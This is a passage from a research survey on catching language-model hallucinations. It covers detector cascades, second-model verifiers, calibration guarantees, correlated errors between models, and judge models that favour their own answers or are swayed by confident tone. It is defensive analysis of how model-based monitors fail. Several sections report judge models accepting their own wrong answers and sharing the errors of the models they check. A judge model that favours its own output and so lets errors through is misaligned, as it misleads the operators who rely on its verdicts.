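On a set of summaries, the method met its target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, consistent with the guarantee of at least 90% for a *δ* of 10%. It gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases, and GPT-4, the strongest model, decided fewer than half of those. Choosing GPT-4's threshold by the observed error rate alone met the target in only 47.5% of trials.

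Calculating the confidence score can use up the savings. Jung and colleagues do it by running each judge up to five times with examples from different human annotators. On a set of chatbot conversations, the five-run version cost 2.8 times as much as a single pass of GPT-4, while a one-run version cost 0.66 times as much. The one-run version gave a verdict on 60.9% of cases, compared with 63.2% for the five-run version.

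Testing many thresholds without a fixed order also loosens the overall limit. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims from image descriptions, tests each threshold against a limit of 10%, but the limit that holds for all of them at once is 17%.

Jung and colleagues' guarantee concerns human preferences, not truth, but the same calculation works if the labels mark answers as correct or wrong. It would then limit errors among accepted answers, whereas Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's procedure limits false alarms. Stricter limits require more labels. Even with no errors in the sample, a 10% limit requires 22 labelled answers above the threshold, and a 1% limit requires 230. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, although Jung and colleagues' method still met its targets when the labelled and new responses came from different chatbots.

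Such a bound would count consistent errors, because the labels identify them, but it couldn't remove them. If 2% of unanimous answers are wrong, no threshold on disagreement is likely to lower the error rate among accepted answers to 1%. With enough labels, the procedure would find no acceptable threshold, and the operator would know to use another signal.

### What recent cascades cost

A cascade starts with a check that takes little compute and runs a more demanding one only if needed. If three checks use *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ units of compute, the cascade uses an average of *c*₁ + *β*₁*c*₂ + *β*₁*β*₂*c*₃ per case, where each *β* is the share of the cases reaching a check that are passed on to the next. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), the first check used token probabilities that the model had already produced, and 57% of cases needed no further check. The cascade used about 72% as much compute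 as running every check on every case.

Saving compute this way can reduce accuracy. *HalluScan* tested a router that sent 40% of questions to a low-compute entailment check and the rest to detectors that sample several answers. Compared with using semantic entropy for every question, the router cut average compute by a factor of about 1.7 but lowered the AUROC from 0.688 to 0.634, losing more than a quarter of semantic entropy's advantage over guessing.

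Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested a cascade that decides whether a document supports a claim. The first stage was Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. When Jev's confidence was too low, the claim went to a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table gives results for 495 human-labelled claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones.

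| System | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The cascade sent about 30% of claims to Astra and cost a third as much as Astra alone, with no measurable difference in balanced accuracy. But it approved more unsupported claims, which is the more serious error in a system meant to stop hallucinations.

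Jev's confidence may have contributed little to the saving. Do Rosario and Atef also sent a similar share of claims to Astra at random, which gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4% at a cost of $2.81. The sample was too small to distinguish this accuracy from Astra's own. Jev's probability separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.87, but its confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72. Routing depends on the second figure, because the router has to predict when Jev is wrong.

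The choice of threshold also affected the apparent saving. When Do Rosario and Atef chose the threshold on the same claims they used for testing, the cascade seemed to reach 75.8% for $1.62. The figures in the table come from thresholds chosen on other claims. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification and is a customer of both models' developers. They have released their predictions and code.

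A perfect router would send Astra only the claims that Jev gets wrong. It would have reached a balanced accuracy of 82.9% for $1.60 per 1,000 claims, so a better signal of Jev's mistakes could improve the cascade far more than sending Astra more claims.

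## How does a second model verify an answer, and how well?

Verifiers work in four main ways, which differ in what the verifier is given. In the sotorasib example, where the detector flagged the reply G12D, the system can ask the verifier the original question without showing it the reply, then compare the two answers. It can show the verifier the reply and ask whether it is right. It can supply the drug's official label and ask whether the label supports the reply. Or it can have the verifier split the reply into separate claims and search for evidence on each one.

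### Answering the question again

A verifier that never sees the original answer can't be swayed by how convincing it sounds. The two-stage method of Xue and colleagues works this way. It builds on an idea from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which also tested rewording the question. In one of its examples, GPT-3.5 said that 3,691 is not prime, wrongly claiming that it is divisible by 7 and 13. The model repeated the mistake each time the researchers asked the same question, but it answered correctly when they asked "Is the number 3691 prime?"

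SAC3 has four steps:

1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question and discards any that change its meaning.
2. The target model answers each rewording.
3. The verifier answers the original question and each rewording.
4. A language model compares each new question and answer with the original pair, scoring 0 if they mean the same and 1 if they don't.

The last step compares question-answer pairs because different answers can agree when the questions differ. "Yes" to "Is 3,691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3,691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?"

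The final score is

score = *Z*(target, reworded) + *λ* × [*Z*(verifier, original) + *Z*(verifier, reworded)],

where each *Z* is the average disagreement for that group of answers, and *λ* sets how much weight the verifier gets. If eight of the target's ten new answers disagree with the original, along with the verifier's answer to the original question and nine of its ten answers to the rewordings, the score is 0.8 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.7 when *λ* is 1.

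The table gives AUROCs on two sets of GPT-3.5's answers, which the researchers labelled by hand. The verifier was Guanaco-33b, an open model.

| Answers compared with the original | HotpotQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, same question | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Target model, reworded questions | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Verifier only | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Target model on reworded questions, plus verifier | 0.87 | 0.77 |

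Rewording helped on both HotpotQA and NQ-Open, but adding the verifier helped only on HotpotQA, where it was stronger than the target model. A larger *λ* worked better on HotpotQA and a smaller one on NQ-Open, so to set *λ*, an operator needs some idea of which model is stronger.

In SAC3's most impressive result, rewording raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99 on questions about prime numbers. This is less informative than it looks, because every number in the test was prime and a detector that flagged every "no" would have scored 1.0.

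Verifiers can also fail to give an answer. Zhang and colleagues asked whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and tested only wrong answers. Rewording the question caught 97% of them. Checking against a second model, Guanaco, caught only 46%, largely because Guanaco often responded that it lacked the information. Combining the two methods caught 86%, fewer than rewording alone. These models date from 2023, but any system that uses a verifier needs a rule for what to do when the verifier has no answer.

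Having a second model answer the question afresh can expose errors specific to the target model or to the wording of the question. It can't show which model is wrong when the two disagree, and it misses any error that both make. It works best for short answers. Xue and colleagues limited their tests to question answering partly because it is often unclear whether two long passages agree.

### Reading the answer and judging it

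A verifier that reads the answer can accept a good novel about the sea even if it would have recommended a different one. It can also check the answer's reasoning, for example by doing one division to show that 3,691 is not divisible by 7. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat contradictions and faulty logic within an answer as a separate type of hallucination. A verifier can often find these without outside information.

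The way an answer is presented can influence the second model's verdict. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that language models used as judges agree well with people overall, but favour answers because of their position, because of their length or because the judge wrote them. It adds that good average performance can hide these systematic failures.

Overall agreement can also make a lenient judge look good. *MAM-AI* compared several judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether a medical answer met a criterion.

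| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement when physicians said "met" | Agreement when physicians said "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving everything | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |

GPT-5 had the lowest overall agreement of the three models. It found the most failures, but it also rejected about 30% of the criteria that physicians considered met. A verifier must both catch failures and accept criteria that are met, and a single overall percentage doesn't measure these separately.

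Judge models do better when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a language model's verdicts on 500 individual facts were 92% accurate for short answers and 94% for long ones. The model was told mostly to check whether two statements meant the same thing, and to use its own knowledge only sparingly. Verifying the answer to a user's new question is harder because there is no reference answer. Even when a judge has a reference answer, it may not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines failures in which the judge's own knowledge interferes.

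Training can adapt a verifier to one target model. In *HIVE*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) trained a small Qwen model to judge answers from diffusion language models, which refine a whole answer over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. One version of the verifier read only the question and answer, and another also received a compressed record of the target model's internal states during the last eight steps. Adding the record raised the AUROC by 0.017 to 0.046 across two target models and three question sets, so the text alone does not contain all the useful evidence. But the training and test labels came mainly from the same Qwen model, which was given the correct answers, so both verifiers may have learned some of that model's labelling tendencies.

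### Checking the answer against a document

A document-grounded verifier checks whether a source supports the answer to a question. Lynx, the detector used in the MAM-AI study, is a Llama 3 model built for this task. Like HaluGate, this kind of verifier can catch an error that the target model repeats every time, but it can't catch an error in the source and may reject a true statement that the source doesn't mention.

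This task is still hard for current frontier models. According to figures from do Rosario and Atef, GPT-6 Astra approved 14.1% of unsupported claims. The figures also imply that it rejected about 38% of the claims that people considered supported.

### The MAM-AI audit

The MAM-AI study used two verifiers in sequence. It gave three models the same 2,989 questions about maternal and newborn care, each with up to three guideline passages already rated highly relevant. Two of the models, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemma 3n E4B, are small enough to run on a phone, and the third, Qwen3.5-397B, is much larger. Each model answered under three prompts, for nine runs in all.

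GPT-5 sorted each answer that Lynx-70B had flagged into one of five categories: contradiction, unsupported addition, omission, refusal or unclear. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations. Omissions did not count because they contain no invented information.

For Gemma 4 with the prompt chosen for the app, GPT-5 found 44 contradictions, 55 unsupported additions, 26 omissions and 7 refusals. The contradictions and unsupported additions count as hallucinations, so the hallucination rate was 99 out of 2,989, or 3.3%. Across the three prompts, the rate was 2.6% to 3.6% for Gemma 4, 6.3% to 6.7% for Gemma 3n and 1.0% to 3.7% for Qwen.

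The study also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a judge of hallucinations. It already used this model to score medical answers against criteria, because the model's approval rate was the closest to the physicians'. But gpt-oss-120b failed the validation tests set in advance for detecting hallucinations, because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Lynx made similar mistakes, so the study added GPT-5 as a second step. A judge that performs well on one task may therefore need a separate test before it is used for another.

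The study's figures for Lynx are hard to reconcile. It reports a precision of 36% to 57%, but in the Gemma 4 run above, 99 of the 132 sorted flags (75%) were real hallucinations. The same calculation gives 47% to 93% across the nine runs. These counts leave out the "unclear" category, but the study describes it as small.

The evidence that Lynx caught most hallucinations is even weaker. The study describes Lynx as a high-recall detector but gives no recall figure. In each run, GPT-5 checked 50 answers that Lynx had passed, and the study used the results to estimate how many hallucinations Lynx had missed. For Gemma 4 with the app's prompt, this raised the estimated hallucination rate from 3.3% to 23.1%. If that estimate is right, Lynx would have caught about one hallucination in seven.

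The study rejects these higher estimates because they seem to measure answer length. Qwen's wordiest run had the lowest rate by the main method, at 1.0%, but the highest by this one, at 96.0%. According to the study, GPT-5 was penalising sound medical statements just because the three passages didn't include them. That is plausible, but the study's own definition of an unsupported addition covers any clinical claim that goes beyond the passages. The main rates are therefore best read as the share of answers that both models rejected, and the true rates could be considerably higher.

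The study traced 16 flags to guideline passages that contradicted each other, rather than to the models. For example, one World Health Organization document says the active phase of labour starts when the cervix has dilated to 4 centimetres, and another says 5, so an answer that follows one contradicts the other.

The study also claims that the audit "shares no blind spot with what it audits" because GPT-5 belongs to a different model family from Lynx, Gemma and Qwen, but it does not test this. A test would need independent human labels to show how often the verifiers missed the same errors as the models they were checking. No clinician reviewed the answers, and the study lists relying on a single model family for the sorting step as a limitation.

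The audit counts an error only if Lynx flags it and GPT-5 confirms it, so an error that either model misses goes uncounted, even if the model families miss different kinds of errors.

### Searching for evidence on each claim

The last procedure doesn't need a supplied document. Suppose the reply includes the sentence "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D and received US approval in 2021." The verifier splits this into two claims, rewrites each to make sense by itself, and searches for evidence on both. It should find that the first is false and the second is true, so the system can correct the mistake and keep the rest.

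Obeso and colleagues used a similar procedure, in which Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label entities. It caught 81% of planted errors but wrongly marked 16% of unchanged items as false. At that rate, if the mistakes are independent, an answer with five true claims has a 58% chance of having at least one wrongly rejected.

With search, a verifier can catch errors even on questions it couldn't answer by itself. But it may find an unreliable page, or treat a failed search as proof that a claim is false, as GPT-5.1 often did when it checked references for Kim and colleagues. Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove a qualification that made a claim true. Checking each claim separately also won't reveal when a conclusion doesn't follow from true claims.

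Searches also cost money and take time, so *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes using them selectively. The judge first gives a verdict without searching, and the system accepts it if the judge is confident enough. Otherwise, the system searches the web to fill gaps in the judge's knowledge. This reduces the number of searches, but when the judge is confident in a wrong verdict, the system accepts it without looking for evidence that would correct it.

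### What happens to the 2,250 flagged answers?

In the earlier invented example, a detector flagged 2,250 of 10,000 answers, of which 350 were hallucinations and 1,900 were correct. Suppose a verifier rejects 80% of the flagged hallucinations and 10% of the flagged correct answers. It then rejects 280 hallucinations and 190 correct answers. Of the original 500 hallucinations, 220 remain, because the verifier accepted 70 and the detector never flagged 150. If the system withholds every rejected answer, 2.3% of the 9,530 answers it delivers are wrong, compared with 5% at the start.

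Verifying all 10,000 answers with the same error rates would leave only 100 hallucinations, but it would reject 950 correct answers. Flagging first therefore lets through 120 more hallucinations, but it wrongly rejects 760 fewer answers and requires 7,750 fewer checks.

About 60% of the verifier's condemnations are right, compared with 15.6% of the detector's flags. The general relation is

odds after verification = odds before × (share of hallucinations condemned / share of correct answers condemned).

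In this example, the verifier rejects (350/1,900) × (0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.47 hallucinations for each correct answer it rejects, or about three for every two. Most of the answers it rejects will be hallucinations only if it rejects hallucinations at more than 5.4 times the rate at which it rejects correct answers.

The next table applies rates from three real tests to the same 2,250 answers.

| Verifier | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers condemned | Condemnations that are right |
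|---|---|---|---|
| Invented verifier | 280 | 190 | 60% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, searching the web | 284 | 304 | 48% |
| GPT-5, judging medical criteria | 287 | 568 | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra, checking claims against documents | 301 | 728 | 29% |

The tests used different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the models. It shows that real verifiers can catch errors as well as the hypothetical verifier but reject far more correct answers. They could also do worse on flagged answers than in these tests, because the correct answers a detector flags tend to concern rare facts or use unusual wording, and a verifier may misjudge them for the same reasons.

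Wrongful condemnations do more damage if the system replaces answers instead of withholding them, because the replacement for a correct answer may be false.

### Judgements with no answer to look up

Many useful judgements, such as whether a research plan is worth pursuing, have no agreed answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

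Ten researchers scored 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four people scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. On these pairs, other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference about 77% of the time.

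The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60% of the pairs. The others agreed on about 41% or more, and none was clearly better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but most of the others did not improve consistently.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes of error. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the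 prompt, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

The test may understate what both people and models can do. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The study allowed 150 minutes for every 15 proposals, which supports the first point.

A verifier this unreliable would add little to a pipeline. If it rejected 60% of bad answers and 40% of good ones, precision in the invented example would rise only from 15.6% to about 22%.

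Some research judgements can be checked later by running the experiment. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a new paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and predicted the results. Their predictions were more accurate than a base rate, but the models' own reading and searching did not measurably improve the predictions. *rTaste* also found no evidence that the experiment a model chose as its best was better than the first one it wrote down.

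## When does the verifier share the first model's mistakes?

A second model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same error. In the invented example, the verifier rejected 80% of the 350 flagged hallucinations, or 280. If the verifier has learned many of the same falsehoods as the target model, that rate might drop to 50%, and it would reject only 175. It would still wrongly reject 190 correct answers, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. Of the answers the system delivers, 3.4% would be wrong instead of 2.3%.

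The size of the drop depends on how closely the two models' errors are correlated. Suppose each model is wrong on a share *e* of questions, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always fail on the same questions. When the target model is wrong, the chance that the verifier is wrong too is

*e* + *r*(1 − *e*).

If both models have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the chance that the verifier is wrong when the first model is wrong is 10%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, which is typical of the models in one study below, the chance is 45%.

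Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than disagreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that when two judges disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree.

Some businesses already rely on this kind of agreement. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a GWI survey of UK business leaders, some of whom use one AI to fact-check another. Of those surveyed, 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. That figure covers AI-generated insights in general, so it doesn't measure how well cross-checking works.

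### How often do two models give the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses results from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. This leaves out agreement on correct answers, which any two accurate models will have.

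When both models in a pair answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

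Models can share wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The verifier still misses the error when it picks the same tempting option as the target model. Suppose a verifier answers each question without seeing the target model's answer, and is wrong on half of the questions that the target gets wrong. If 60% of those wrong answers match the target's, the system accepts 30% of the target's errors. On another 20%, the verifier gives a different wrong answer, and the disagreement still reveals the error.

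Models from the same developer had modestly more errors in common. Sharing a developer added 7 percentage points to the agreement rate on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, and sharing a base architecture added 8 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where the regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. The same increase in accuracy adds only about 5 points on Hugging Face.

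A different measure shows the same trend. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If each question has four options and both models give the correct one a probability of 0.8 on average, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.653. An observed agreement of 0.80 then gives a similarity of 0.42. When the researchers divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band, similarity was higher in the more accurate bands.

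Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without reference answers. The judges approved more answers from models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity caused the higher approval rates.

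### How much do several verifiers add?

A system could ask several verifiers and follow the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures what the extra opinions are worth with a formula from survey sampling. If *n* judges make independent errors, each with variance *s*², their average error has variance *s*²/*n*. If every pair of judges has correlation *r*, the variance is *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is

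effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Here *r* is the average correlation between two judges' records of right and wrong answers. It measures whether they fail on the same items, not whether they give the same wrong answer.

Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was judging entailment, as entailment models do in many detectors. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. On another task, choosing the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44, which gives 1.99 votes. Adding judges would help little, because with a correlation of 0.391 the number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

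The majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items in the main task, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right on about 94%. On the three other tasks, the best judge beat the majority by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but an operator would need labelled answers to know which judge was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

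Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the nine judges counted as only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

Asking one verifier repeatedly has a similar limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a system that releases an answer only if it passes every check, and in which some wrong answers can be more likely to pass than others. Suppose the verifier always accepts 20 of 100 wrong answers and has a 10% chance of accepting each of the other 80 on each check. One check lets through 28 on average, two let through 20.8 and three about 20.1. If every wrong answer had the same 28% chance of passing each independent check, three checks would let through only about two.

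The 20 errors that always pass are the ones the target model tends to make and the verifier tends to miss. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* therefore recommends testing a verifier on the target model's own errors rather than on artificial ones. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet caught 81% of the errors that Obeso and colleagues had planted, but it may catch a smaller share of those a target model makes naturally.

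### Do models of a different design make different errors?

A verifier that works differently from the target model might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this idea by comparing two such models with three fast, lower-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The two were Jev, the classifier-like model described earlier, and Perplexity's Decider, which also returns probabilities and writes no text. All five judged whether, or how well, texts such as essays and chatbot replies met set criteria, and the researchers checked their 5,003 judgements against human ones.

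Rao and Callison-Burch checked the three language models' verdicts on Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets that mostly use graded scales. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The expected rates already account for shared habits such as marking too low, because they are based on how often each language model gave that wrong rating to similar items.

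Human disagreement explains some of the overlap. On the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Most of the tasks are about quality rather than fact, so the percentages may not apply to hallucinations.

The cascades had little to gain because Jev and the language models shared errors. A cascade that keeps Jev's confident verdicts can improve on its language model only where Jev is right and the language model would have been wrong. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, no cascade using the lower-priced language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. When the second stage was a more expensive model, the largest gain over the best single judge from either price tier was 1.7 points. The cascades did save money, and on seven of the nine datasets, one that started with Jev matched the best language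 model for less than half its cost.

The language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident. A detector based on uncertainty misses confident errors, so if factual errors follow the same pattern, a verifier would do worse on the errors the detector misses than on those it flags. Sending every answer to the verifier would then catch fewer hallucinations than the verifier's success rate on flagged answers suggests.

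### Do models favour their own answers?

When a model verifies its own answer, it may be biased for or against text it wrote. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On one benchmark, the models' own ratings ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. Models still preferred their own wrong answers at times, mainly on questions they handled badly.

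In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this harmful preference depends on who wrote the answer. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was inferior and replaced it with an inferior answer from another model. Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answers with an average probability of 39%, only 7 points higher than for the replacements. For Gemma 2 9B, the average was 44%, which was 23 points higher than for the replacements.

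About half of the earlier findings that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined were no longer statistically significant. In their introduction, they attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but in their abstract they use the same figure for the share covered by the findings that remained significant, so the exact share due to uncertainty is unclear.

If a model misses an error because it favours its own text, a different verifier of the same ability should help. If it misses the error because it can't answer the question, the system needs a verifier that can, or outside evidence.

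In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. In a second test, each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written each one. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how often each model's errors were accepted in general. If a judge accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, odds 2.3 times higher would mean accepting about 78% of its own.

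### Confident wording, refusals and weak verifiers

Verifiers also respond to how an answer sounds, though the size of the effect can depend heavily on the judging method. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers made one of two candidate answers more assertive. With an ordinary judging prompt, this raised the probability of a verdict for that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was 8 to 14 points with a method whose rubric included fluency and authority, but at most 2 points with another method.

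Newer judges resist some kinds of pressure fairly well. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) told judges that 90% of people preferred one response, and the typical 2026 language model kept its original verdict in 89% of cases. But adding an emotional tone to the better response changed many verdicts, while adding one to the worse response changed almost none. A verifier could therefore reject a correct answer because of its tone.

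The two stages can also share false alarms, as Lynx and gpt-oss-120b did over refusals and omissions in the MAM-AI study. For example, the detector may flag "I don't know" and the verifier may then wrongly reject it too. In the invented example, if shared errors like this raised the verifier's wrongful rejections from 10% to 30% of flagged correct answers, it would reject 570 of them instead of 190.

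A verifier less accurate than the target model can also overrule correct answers. When Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key, the scores were too high for models less accurate than the one supplying the key and too low for more accurate ones. Suppose the target model is right on 90 of 100 questions and the verifier on 80. If the system rejects every answer that differs from the verifier's, it will reject at least ten correct ones.

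### Which remedies help?

**Using another model family.** *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. It measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers it checks. In the invented example, 84.4% of flagged answers are correct. If the verifier catches 80% of the hallucinations, 96.1% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 11.6 points. If it catches 50%, the gain is 6.3 points.

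Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from models in another family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Verification helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, so it may help less with factual recall.

Kohli's results suggest that using a verifier from a different model family is not enough to prevent shared mistakes. Judges from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93. An operator would do better to test candidate verifiers on a sample of the target model's real errors than to choose one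 by its family.

**Hiding the first answer.** A verifier that can't see the original answer may still make the same mistake. When Jin and colleagues had models answer again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers matched the old ones or were compatible with them. On all five datasets, a check that hid the original answer accepted more wrong answers than one that showed it. These models were checking their own answers, so the results count less against hiding the answer from a different model.

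**Using outside evidence.** Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check called MirageCheck. For example, if a model places a mass in the left lung and a fresh attempt places it in the right, the model turns this difference into a neutral question about which side the mass is on. A new copy of the model then records what the image shows, without access to either answer. The system keeps the original answer only if this record supports it.

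With MirageCheck, the models accepted 40% of wrong answers on average, compared with 73% with ordinary self-checking. However, the reported averages imply that they also rejected about 38% of correct answers, up from 16%. MirageCheck therefore made the models' acceptances more reliable, but not their rejections.

A program can verify some claims in place of a language model. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record that links each claim to its source. For a measurement or a quotation, a program retrieves the source and compares it with the claim, so this check can't share a language model's misconceptions. In the sotorasib example, the program could compare the mutation in the answer with the one in a drug database. Claims that require inference may still need a language model, which could share the first model's mistakes.

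**Asking people.** Kohli estimates that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate is probably too high, because Kohli draws each label at random from the pooled human answers, which hides any bias shared within a group. Still, people seem to contribute something that another model doesn't. On all seven graded datasets in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels.

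If people reviewed only the cases where the two models disagree, they would miss every shared error. In the reworked example, the verifier accepts 1,885 flagged answers, of which 175 are hallucinations. A person who checked a random 200 of the accepted answers would find about 19 hallucinations, compared with about eight if the verifier caught 80% of the flagged hallucinations. An operator could therefore learn from a fairly small sample that the verifier shares more errors than assumed.

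### What a weaker verifier can add

A verifier can help even if it is less accurate than the target model overall, as long as it is right on some questions that the target gets wrong. Some weaker verifiers helped in this way in Xue and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the target model is right on 90 of 100 questions and the verifier on 70, including six of the ten that the target misses. The verifier's answers can expose those six errors, but they also conflict with 26 correct answers. A system should therefore treat disagreement as a reason to check the answer further rather than replace it.

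Goel and colleagues found direct evidence that small models can contain knowledge that larger ones lack. They trained small models on particular tasks, then trained larger models either on the small models' labels or, for comparison, on correct labels. When the small model got a test question right and the larger model trained on correct labels got it wrong, the larger model trained on the small model's labels was right 42% of the time. It could only have learned those answers from the small model. The larger models also tended to improve more when the small model was less similar to them.

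Weak verifiers can complement each other too. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) used two small Qwen models, with about 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to check answers from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers set a limit of 25% on each of two kinds of verification error. A method that combined the two models met both limits on all four datasets, while neither model alone met both limits on any of them.
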